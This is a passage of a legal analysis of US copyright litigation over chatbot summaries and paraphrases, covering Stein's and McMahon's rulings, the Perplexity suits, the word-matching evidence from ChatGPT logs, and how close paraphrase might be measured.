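In October 2025 Stein considered a class action by authors including George R. R. Martin, who wrote *A Game of Thrones*. The authors alleged that ChatGPT could accurately summarise their books and outline sequels. Because they had not attached examples to their complaint, OpenAI argued that the court could not judge similarity. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein considered examples the authors submitted later, because the complaint depended on them. He found that the authors had also alleged actual copying, since they said OpenAI had access to their books and ChatGPT's outputs drew on them.

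Stein discussed two outputs in detail: a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, the second book in Martin's series. eWeek's *George R.R. Martin Sues Microsoft and OpenAI for Infringement* reports that the prompt asked for a detailed outline that "takes the story in a different direction". ChatGPT proposed a book called "A Dance with Shadows", which would depart from the events of Martin's third book. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* notes that the outline kept the series' settings and main characters, such as Tyrion, Sansa and Daenerys.

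Stein again used the more discerning observer test. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, he treated characters, plot and setting as protected, and set aside stock characters, stock themes, standard scenes and abstract ideas. He said an observer "could easily conclude" that the summary was substantially similar to the novel, because it conveyed the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He thought a reasonable jury could reach the same conclusion about the sequel outline, and added in a footnote that the ordinary observer test would not have changed his ruling.

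OpenAI had argued that these outputs were like the news summaries Stein had cleared in April. In another footnote, he replied that the news summaries were different because they repeated only unprotected elements such as facts, and because they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. The second reason does not separate the cases, because a summary of fewer than 580 words also differs from a 694-page novel in length, and almost certainly in style. The distinction therefore depends on the first reason, which is sound because Martin invented the execution of Ned Stark, while the Center's reporters investigated real events.

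Stein's comparison with earlier cases on fiction is harder to justify. He acknowledged that the outputs did not recount "every intricate plot twist", Newman's phrase about the *Twin Peaks* guide. But Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes him calling the outputs "conceptually similar" to that guide's plot summaries, although "admittedly less detailed". He drew the same comparison with *Penguin Random House v. Colting*, a case about children's versions of famous novels. The lead defendant, Fredrik Colting, also wrote the book about an elderly Holden Caulfield that led to Salinger's 2009 lawsuit.

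The law professor Sag (2025) thinks Stein's reasoning threatens ordinary plot summaries. Sag compared the ChatGPT summary with Wikipedia's 800-word summary of the same novel and found that they described much of the same plot. Both explain the conflict between the Starks and the Lannisters and reveal the secret relationship between Cersei and Jaime. If ChatGPT's shorter summary is substantially similar to the novel, Wikipedia's seems to be too.

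This is a good argument against Stein's use of the word "easily". But it does not prove that the ChatGPT summary is lawful, because both texts might copy protected expression and still be fair use. Sag accepts that fair use could make such summaries lawful. Techdirt answers that getting a ruling on that defence can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which few people who write about novels could afford.

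Stein decided only what a jury could find about two outputs, so Techdirt goes too far in suggesting that the ruling would effectively outlaw many book reports. He did not rule on the authors' other examples, most of which he called "significantly less detailed", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*. A paragraph that gives a novel's premise and one or two plot turns could still be too general to infringe.

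### Summaries that were mostly copies

Cohere sells AI models called Command to businesses. Command can fetch articles from the web and use them to answer a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. News and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast and *The Guardian*, sued Cohere over the answers. The publishers called some answers "substitutive summaries", meaning summaries detailed enough to replace reading the article.

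Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the part of the copyright claim about these summaries. It argued that Command puts "the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" and that any copying of expression was minimal. The publishers had attached 75 examples, filling 125 pages. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, 50 included word-for-word copying and the other 25 mixed it with close paraphrase. Diab mentions an answer that reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with tiny changes.

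In November 2025 McMahon let the claim continue. She considered only the original elements in the publishers' presentation of the facts, and asked whether Command had copied enough of them, judged by both amount and importance. Cohere argued, much as OpenAI had in the Center's case, that the summaries differed from the articles in tone, style, length and sentence structure. McMahon answered that some of the summaries were nearly identical to the articles. She also declined to set a fixed amount of copying that a plaintiff must show.

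McMahon's ruling therefore does not conflict with Stein's dismissal of the Center's claim, because the judges considered very different outputs. But she paid more attention than Stein to an article's structure. She relied partly on the allegation that Command had been "parroting the piece's organization, writing style, and punctuation". An article's organisation is close to what Newman meant by the sequence and arrangement of a letter.

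Judge McMahon's ruling gives little guidance on a summary that keeps an article's organisation but none of its wording, because all 75 examples included some word-for-word copying. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* suggests that Cohere may have meant its argument to apply to summaries without copied passages, but McMahon did not read it that way. Publishers have a good reason to include in their complaints examples that mix copying and paraphrase, because the copied passages can get the paraphrases past a motion to dismiss.

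### Ziff Davis and the Perplexity lawsuits

Ziff Davis, which owns technology and entertainment sites such as CNET and IGN, also sued OpenAI. OpenAI moved to dismiss six of its nine claims, but not the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed Ziff Davis's copyrights. The December ruling in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025) therefore does not address whether any output was substantially similar to an article.

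Stein considered the outputs under a different claim, that OpenAI had distributed copies of articles after removing copyright notices and similar information. OpenAI argued that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained such copies from ChatGPT. Stein replied that if they could obtain copies, it was plausible that other users had too. Ziff Davis alleged that it had also found "close paraphrases", but Stein relied on examples of complete copies and did not need to say how close a paraphrase must be. He also dismissed a state-law claim for unjust enrichment because federal copyright law displaces such claims.

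The lawsuits against Perplexity could produce a clearer ruling on summaries. Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which searches the web and writes a reply using what it finds. In its complaint, The New York Times (2025) alleges that these replies are "identical or substantially similar" to its content. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that Perplexity denies copying protected expression and calls it a "bedrock principle" that nobody can own facts or ideas.

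But Perplexity's motions to dismiss mostly concern who makes the copy. In November 2025, it argued against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster that the user who extracts the text is responsible, not the company that supplies the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports that Perplexity also called the prompts behind the examples "atypical usage". The publishers replied that Perplexity copies their articles and generates the answers in one process, so it cannot shift responsibility to its users.

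Perplexity has made the same argument against the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. The argument is less convincing for a system that finds the article and composes the answer than for a photocopier, whose owner may not know what a customer copies. Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) reports that the newspapers say much the same in their opposition. If Perplexity wins on this point, the publishers could lose their direct claims over outputs without any judge comparing a summary with an article.

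Perplexity's second motion against the two newspapers, in April 2026, came closer to the question of similarity. Perplexity argued that they had failed to allege infringing outputs for "nearly every asserted copyright", according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026). This objection is serious if each article is a separate work, as the Second Circuit held in *Comline*, because copying one article would not infringe the copyright in the others. But it would only narrow the newspapers' claims over outputs, since they could still sue over the articles for which they have matching answers.

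The motion appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. Other rulings involving Perplexity have addressed different issues. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled on jurisdiction and venue, letting a suit by the publishers of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* stay in New York, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling about tools that evade tests designed to block automated copying, an issue that would matter even if every resulting answer were lawful.

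### Newman's method applied to a news summary

Newman's idea of a protected sequence would sometimes give a different result from the one Stein reached on news. Suppose a newspaper prints this passage:

"The county's new ambulance has a heated floor, a refrigerator and a brass plaque with the commissioner's name on it. It does not have a driver. On 9 June, Ruth Alder, 71, waited fifty minutes for a crew from the next county. Someone had polished the plaque that morning."

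A chatbot might summarise the passage in one sentence: "Ruth Alder, 71, waited 50 minutes for an ambulance on 9 June because her county had bought a vehicle but had no driver for it." Stein, McMahon and Newman would surely all allow this, because it reports the main facts, starts from a different point and drops the details that give the passage its force.

Now suppose the chatbot produces a list instead:

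- The county's latest ambulance comes with underfloor heating, a fridge and a metal nameplate honouring the commissioner.
- What it lacks is anyone to drive it.
- On 9 June, 71-year-old Ruth Alder spent 50 minutes waiting for a neighbouring county's team.
- The nameplate had received a fresh shine earlier that day.

Every line of the list states a fact, and hardly any of the reporter's phrases survive. Under Stein's reasoning in the Center's case, a court would probably dismiss a claim over this list because it uses bullet points, new sentences and new wording. Newman would probably treat the list as a close paraphrase. The reporter chose to describe the luxuries before revealing that there was no driver, and to return to the plaque at the end. That order implies that the commissioner is vain, and the list implies it in the same way.

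Newman's method works better for this list, because the events did not dictate the order. The polishing happened before the fifty-minute wait, but the reporter put it last for effect. A court could protect that choice without stopping anyone from recounting the events in chronological order. If the reporter had described the call, the wait and the crew's arrival in the order they happened, a court would have no comparable choice to protect. *Comline* also supports treating the list as a copy, since the infringing abstracts in that case followed the articles sentence by sentence.

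Even so, the newspaper might lose. The passage has about 50 words, which is only 5% of a 1,000-word article and well below the 20% that the Second Circuit narrowly excused in *Comline*. If the rest of the chatbot's answer rearranged the facts, one borrowed passage would probably not be enough for infringement. The newspaper would have a much better claim if the chatbot had worked through the whole article like this, which is a natural way to answer a request for its main points.

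### Newman's method applied to a plot summary

Newman would agree with Stein that a summary of *A Game of Thrones* can copy protected expression even if all its sentences are new, because Martin invented both the events and the causes that connect them, including the reason Ned Stark is executed.

Newman also asked how closely a paraphrase follows the original, and here the authors' case is weaker. At about 15 words per event, 580 words would cover about 39 events, or one for every 18 pages of the novel. The summary has to leave out most of the scenes, the dialogue and the characters' gradual discoveries. The *Twin Peaks* chapter, by comparison, spent nearly six pages on each television episode. The ChatGPT summary is more detailed than the short opera synopses Newman discussed in that case, but it seems closer to them than to the television guide.

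On Newman's reasoning, a jury might find that the summary took a substantial part of Martin's plot, so Stein could properly let the claim continue. But the question is much closer than the word "easily" suggests. A longer summary would change the answer. If a user asked for 200 words on each chapter of a 70-chapter novel, the chatbot would produce 14,000 words in the original order, which would look much more like the *Twin Peaks* chapter.

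Copyright protection for a work's sequence does not help in assessing the sequel outline, because ChatGPT's user had asked for a story that departed from Martin's plot, which left little sequence to copy. Stein relied instead on the characters and settings, and Newman did not have to decide in 1987 how far copyright protects those. Salinger's later suit over the elderly Holden Caulfield is a closer comparison, because Colting had also put another author's character into a new story.

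### What each side can argue

Publishers' best argument is that a chatbot can reword text so easily. Comline needed staff to rewrite each article, while a chatbot can do it in seconds. If new sentences and bullet points always avoided infringement, a company could copy the organisation of every article it retrieved and have software replace the wording. Newman's protection of creative sequences helps publishers argue against that result.

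The economic version of the argument is weaker. A commentator quoted by Bloomberg Law describes the publishers' claim against Perplexity as being that summaries are "an economic replacement for our product". That may be true, but readers who want only the facts can get them lawfully from someone else. Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* think publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that the practice dilutes the market for human journalism.

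The developers' best argument on news is that the public needs to be free to repeat facts, including facts that only one newspaper has found. A rule that protected the order of facts in every article would make people rearrange them just to avoid a lawsuit. On fiction, the developers can rely on Sag's comparison with Wikipedia. People have long told each other what happens in novels, and a short account rarely gives readers what they wanted from the book.

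Developers can also rely on fair use. Diab argues that courts should consider everything a chatbot does, not just the summary. A user can ask it to explain a point, compare several sources or rewrite the answer for a child. Diab compares this with the Supreme Court's *Sony* decision on video recorders, which protected a technology with many lawful uses.

The comparison with video recorders is limited because Sony sold a machine and had no part in what its customers recorded, while a chatbot company's system writes each answer. Diab's broader argument also resembles the mistake that Leval admitted making in *Salinger*, when he let the value of the whole biography excuse each passage Hamilton had borrowed. A chatbot may be very useful for comparing ten sources, but that usefulness does not explain why it needed to follow one article closely from beginning to end.

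Diab accepts that evidence about users could decide the question. A detailed summary is probably replacing some articles if many people read it and stop there, but the case for fair use is better if most go on to ask about other sources. He also notes that the U.S. Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when its purpose is to summarise or abridge the retrieved works. Even if a summary contains no protected expression, there may be a separate dispute about the copy the system made when it fetched the article.

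Stein expressly took no view on fair use when he let the authors' claim continue, and he did not need to consider it when he dismissed the Center's claim. That dismissal decided the claim over the summaries in the Center's exhibit, unless an appeals court reverses it. Martin and the publishers suing Cohere have won only the chance to prove their claims, and none of these rulings binds another judge. In early November 2026, the parties in the OpenAI litigation were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

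## Would the evidence used in AI cases detect close paraphrase?

Most of the evidence would not detect close paraphrase. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the news publishers and the book authors all asked Judge Stein to decide major issues without a trial. Their publicly available figures on ChatGPT's answers are mostly counts of matching strings of words, and a close paraphrase contains few of those. The figures are good evidence that ChatGPT seldom recites an article or a book, but they don't show how often it rewords one line by line.

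### What OpenAI counted

The main evidence is a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI says its expert searched the sample for the news publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying. OpenAI also says the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and that the longest verbatim matches were 29 and 43 words.

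OpenAI filed a brief of the same name against the book authors, whose case covers 212 books. There the expert counted near-verbatim text as well and found 14 instances. Twelve of them were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. OpenAI reports the three main searches as follows:

| Search | Conversations | Instances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, news articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
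| OpenAI's expert, books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side, books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) makes the same point without giving a number, saying that years of evidence-gathering gave the authors "virtually no examples of real-world outputs matching their works".

The percentages are tiny partly because they are calculated from every conversation in the sample, including those unrelated to the plaintiffs' works. It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT copied an article when someone asked about it. If 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were about the publishers' articles, for example, 24 instances would be 1.2% of them. A tiny rate can also produce many instances when, as OpenAI says, more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a day, 0.00012% would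 be 1,200 conversations a day, although most would probably copy only a sentence or two.

Both sides also tested how much text they could extract from the models. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no verbatim copying in more than 68,000 answers. When he tried much harder to extract 19 articles, he recovered 2.3% of their text on average. Experts for three of the publisher groups made more than 250 million attempts. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each. The *New York Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, so a rate just under 2.6% could still mean more than 100,000 articles.

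The authors' expert made 5.3 million attempts on the books, and about 28,000 (0.53%) succeeded. His longest result was a 1,899-word passage from *A Game of Thrones*.

The study of 710 articles was a good opportunity to look for close paraphrase, because the expert already had thousands of answers about known articles. In its brief, OpenAI reports only that none of the answers reproduced the articles' text.

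### What the publishers and authors say

The publishers dispute the sample itself, and in July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it for any purpose (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and skewed the sample further by replacing millions of the logs they had requested. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its data for their articles when it had already done so. As a penalty, they want the court to find that the full logs contain "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work.

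That request was still pending in September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, so for now the publishers asked for judgment on outputs against only Microsoft. If their allegations are true, OpenAI's figure of 0.00012% may be too low. But a better sample would still miss reworded articles if the experts searched it the same way.

Word matching could also have determined which conversations the publishers received. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it had offered to find relevant conversations partly through "n-gram matching", a search for shared sequences of words. Used alone, that search would find conversations that repeated an article's wording but miss most that paraphrased it.

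The publishers rely on word matching too. PPC Land reports that the *Times* and the Daily News group want judgment without a trial only for articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The experts remove quoted material before comparing the texts, since an accurate quotation from a senator would match without showing that anyone had copied the reporter. Other articles would go to a jury. This test is a sensible way to prove that a company copied whole articles into a dataset, but it would exclude a paraphrase like Hamilton's.

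The publishers have less precise evidence about summaries. They list tools that other people built on OpenAI's platform, including Bypass Paywall and News Summarizer Ace. Another, Article Reader, offered to summarise paywalled articles and extract their key points. These tools suggest that some people wanted a summary instead of the article, but they don't show how closely the summaries followed the originals.

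The Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that training encoded the plaintiffs' word choice, turns of phrase and characters in the models. It also says that the models reproduce the plaintiffs' books for users, but the public version blacks out the evidence for this. It quotes an OpenAI presentation saying that the training objective made models "want to regurgitate" their training text. The quotation supports the plaintiffs' argument about memorised wording more than any claim about paraphrase.

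### How much of a book can a model recite?

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) studied models that anyone can download and found that memorisation varies enormously from book to book. Even the largest models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely.

One of these was the first Harry Potter book. The researchers measured how likely the model was to reproduce passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words). For about 42% of the book, the model would reproduce such a passage at least half the time. The figure was only 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. An average across hundreds of books could therefore hide a few that a model has memorized almost entirely.

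In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about 4% of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both models have since been replaced, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

These studies measure what someone can extract from a model with effort, while the chat logs show what ordinary users received, so both findings can be right. OpenAI attributes the low rate in its logs to several safeguards. It removes repeated passages from the training data and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. As ChatGPT writes an answer, a filter also compares it with stored sequences from the training data.

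A filter that looks for stored sequences will let most paraphrases through. OpenAI also says that when ChatGPT searches the web, it limits how many words from one source can appear in its answer, but a model can stay within that limit by rewording the source.

A model can also paraphrase a text it hasn't memorised. When ChatGPT fetches a news article, it has the text available while it writes, much as Hamilton had Salinger's letters. A low rate of memorisation therefore doesn't show that close paraphrase is rare, especially in answers based on web searches.

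### Counting the words in Hamilton's paraphrases

Two of Hamilton's paraphrases show how much a word search can miss. Leval had counted both as copying, and the appeals court cited them as close paraphrase in 1987.

Salinger's and Hamilton's versions of the joke about Wendell Willkie share at most five words in a row, "who makes his wife keep". Their versions of the Chaplin scene share at most two, such as "bathing suit". Even "in a bathing suit" does not match, because Salinger named the suit's brand and Hamilton left it out.

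The invented news story about the ambulance shows a further problem. The chatbot's bulleted list kept the reporter's details and order, while its one-sentence summary gave only the main facts:

| Rewording | Longest shared run | Close paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Willkie joke | 5 words | Yes, according to both courts |
| Chaplin scene | 2 words | Yes, according to both courts |
| Bulleted list about the ambulance | 3 words ("On 9 June") | Probably, on Newman's approach |
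| One-sentence summary about the ambulance | 4 words ("Ruth Alder, 71, waited") | No |

The lawful summary shares a longer run of words with the story than the close paraphrase does, because the hardest words to change are often names, dates and numbers, which nobody owns. If the search treats "fifty" and "50" as the same word, the summary's run grows to seven words, while the paraphrase's stays at three.

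None of these examples would come near the publishers' 16-word requirement. The Willkie joke would also fail their other condition, because Hamilton kept three of the nine three-word sequences (33%) in Salinger's description of Willkie, from "a guy" to "for him". He kept no three-word sequences from the Chaplin scene.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. A search for five-word runs would find the Willkie joke, but it would also match any two texts that contain "at the end of the". A search for two-word runs would find the Chaplin scene, but it would also match almost any two English texts. No practical search for shared wording would find the Chaplin scene, which is the clearest copying in the case.

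### Rewording facts is lawful

The *Times* alleges that ChatGPT both recites its articles and "closely" summarises them. OpenAI responds to the first allegation with the counts from the logs, and to the second mostly with a legal argument, that anyone may summarise facts. OpenAI writes that "it would not matter" even if its web-search tool "paraphrases" or "summarizes" facts from the articles.

This is a good answer to many of the publishers' complaints. A user who asks when a museum opens, or which team won a baseball game in 1951, wants a fact. Stein accepted much the same argument when he dismissed the claim over bulleted summaries in April 2025. If experts counted every accurate summary as copying, they would greatly overstate infringement.

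But OpenAI relies partly on *Comline*, where most of the news abstracts infringed because they followed the articles too closely. Under that case, it matters how closely a chatbot paraphrases an article. The chat logs could provide evidence of this, but OpenAI's counts do not measure it.

Word matching also has a practical defence. Reading 20 million conversations at one minute each would take about 160 years of full-time work, so the experts had to narrow them down. Exact matches are quick to find, and they are much harder for the other side to dispute than a judgment that two passages express the same thing.

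Word matching is therefore a useful first step, as long as nobody treats a text without matches as cleared of copying. An expert could use names, dates and subjects to find the conversations about a plaintiff's works, then draw a random sample and compare each answer, passage by passage, with its source, as Leval did with his coloured pens. A language model could do the first reading, but people would need to check its judgments. Even a few hundred comparisons would show more about close paraphrase than another search for matching words across all 20 million conversations.

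Exact matches also help to prove that a defendant drew on the plaintiff's work at all. Such proof matters less when a chatbot has just fetched the article it is summarising, and the main dispute will then usually be about how much protected expression the answer contains.

### Measuring copying without matching words

Researchers have tried to measure copying that changes the words. *CopyBench* (Chen et al., 2024) compared text written by language models with copyrighted fiction, counting shared events and characters as well as exact wording.

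The smaller of two Llama 3 models copied exact wording in 0.2% of cases and copied events or characters in 2.3%. Both rates were much higher for the larger model. The rates for wording and for events or characters come from different tasks, so they don't show that one kind of copying is ten times as common as the other. But a researcher who looked only for exact wording would have found almost no copying in the smaller model.

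Chen and colleagues also tested ways to prevent copying. Methods applied while a model writes mostly reduced exact copying and left non-literal copying in place. Some training methods reduced exact copying but could increase the copying of events and characters. OpenAI's safeguards may work differently, but these results are a good reason not to assume that less recitation means less paraphrase.

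Counting shared events suits fiction but not news, where a lawful summary should contain the same events as the article. A better measure for factual writing would be how many of the reporter's details a summary keeps and whether it keeps them in the same order.

The ambulance story, for example, has seven main details: the heated floor, the refrigerator, the plaque, the missing driver, Ruth Alder's wait, the crew from the next county and the polishing of the plaque. The bulleted list keeps all seven in the original order. The one-sentence summary keeps only the wait and the missing driver, and reverses their order. This measure separates the two texts correctly, whereas the longest shared run ranked them in the wrong order.

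A measure of order would still produce false alarms when an article simply follows the order of events. Someone would have to identify these by reading, even with a better search tool.

### From Google's snippets to ChatGPT's summaries

The developers' argument about lost sales comes largely from Leval's 2015 opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google*, on the search tool that showed short extracts from scanned books. Leval accepted that these "snippets" could cause some lost sales, but he held that there must be a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market for the book.

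He also held that many of the lost sales would not count. He imagined a student who needs to know when Franklin D. Roosevelt caught polio, finds a Google Books snippet from a biography that gives the year as 1921, and no longer needs the book. The biographer may have lost a sale, but only because the student learned a fact that the biographer didn't own. Leval had reasoned the same way about readers of Salinger's letters.

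OpenAI applies this reasoning to the news cases. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news content because it satisfies "user demand for information". OpenAI replies that Leval refused to count exactly this kind of loss, and it seems to be right about that. The publishers would do better to show that readers stayed away because ChatGPT gave them the articles' expression, and close paraphrases would be some of the best evidence of that.

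OpenAI also compares how much text users could see. The experts in the Google case recovered up to 16% of a book, while the publishers' experts recovered less than 4.4% of an article on average. The longest passage from *A Game of Thrones* was about 0.6% of the novel.

The percentages make the comparison look more favourable to OpenAI than it is. Google's 16% consisted of scattered snippets, whereas the passage from *A Game of Thrones* was continuous and more than six pages long, at OpenAI's estimate of 300 words to a page. But it took an expert millions of attempts to get results like this, and OpenAI points out that the same passage is in the free Kindle sample.

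The percentage of copied wording is the wrong measure for summaries, because a summary can tell the reader what happens in a story without containing any of its sentences. Leval relied on the snippets being too fragmented to replace a book, but a summary is meant to be continuous and complete. Google also turned snippets off for books like dictionaries and cookbooks, because a single snippet might be all the reader needed. News articles raise a similar problem because they are short, and a close paraphrase of four paragraphs may leave little reason to read the rest.

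OpenAI's argument is stronger for novels. Someone who wants to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* is unlikely to settle for a short summary. OpenAI adds that George R. R. Martin's own website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. But OpenAI also calls ChatGPT's plot summaries "factual recitations", which seems to conflict with the *Castle Rock* ruling on invented facts. OpenAI would do better to rely on the lack of lost sales than on calling a plot a set of facts.

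The two sides also disagree about what has happened to the publishers' traffic. Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says that the publishers' experts criticised his work without doing a comparable analysis. The publishers answer that the defendants have the burden of proof on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that people clicked through to some of the publishers' sites less often from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, than from ordinary Bing search. The public brief blacks out the figures.

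Neither kind of evidence separates readers who wanted only the facts from readers who were satisfied by copied expression, but an experiment could. Suppose researchers show 1,000 people a freshly organised summary of an article and another 1,000 a close paraphrase with the same facts. If 300 people in the first group click through to the article and only 240 in the second do, the 60-visit difference is a rough estimate of the loss caused by the paraphrase's expression. It excludes visits lost because readers already had the facts, since both texts report them.

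### The US government's position

The United States (2026) filed a statement on 1 September supporting the argument that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. The Justice Department says that treating training as infringement would slow American AI development and harm national security. It asks Stein to consider training separately from a model's later answers, because training alone shows nothing to the public. It compares a model to Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and who did not owe him money each time she later published her own work.

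The comparison helps explain why learning from a text differs from copying it. But if Didion had published a close paraphrase of a Hemingway story, the way she learned to write would not have excused it. The government accepts this distinction, saying that some outputs may not be transformative and that courts can judge outputs case by case for substantial similarity.

The government also says that "at most a very small fraction of outputs" would reveal protected parts of the works. OpenAI's figures support this for word-for-word copying. But the government's legal standard also covers outputs that "substantially" resemble protected expression, and no figure in its statement measures how common those are.

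Outside experts disagree about how much a model's answers should matter. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), by a law professor, argues that courts should judge whether training is transformative by what models produce "under realistic conditions". That would give little weight to the millions of attempts to extract text. But asking a chatbot to summarise an article is realistic, so a test on these terms should include summaries. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

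The motions appear to be undecided as of early December 2026. Stein could rule on training without comparing any ChatGPT summary with its source. OpenAI says in both briefs that a claim about any particular answer would need its own infringement analysis, and the authors have asked for judgment on downloading, training and distribution, not on the summaries. The dispute over web searches is more likely to raise paraphrase, because OpenAI's defence there depends on the claim that ChatGPT takes only facts from the articles it fetches.
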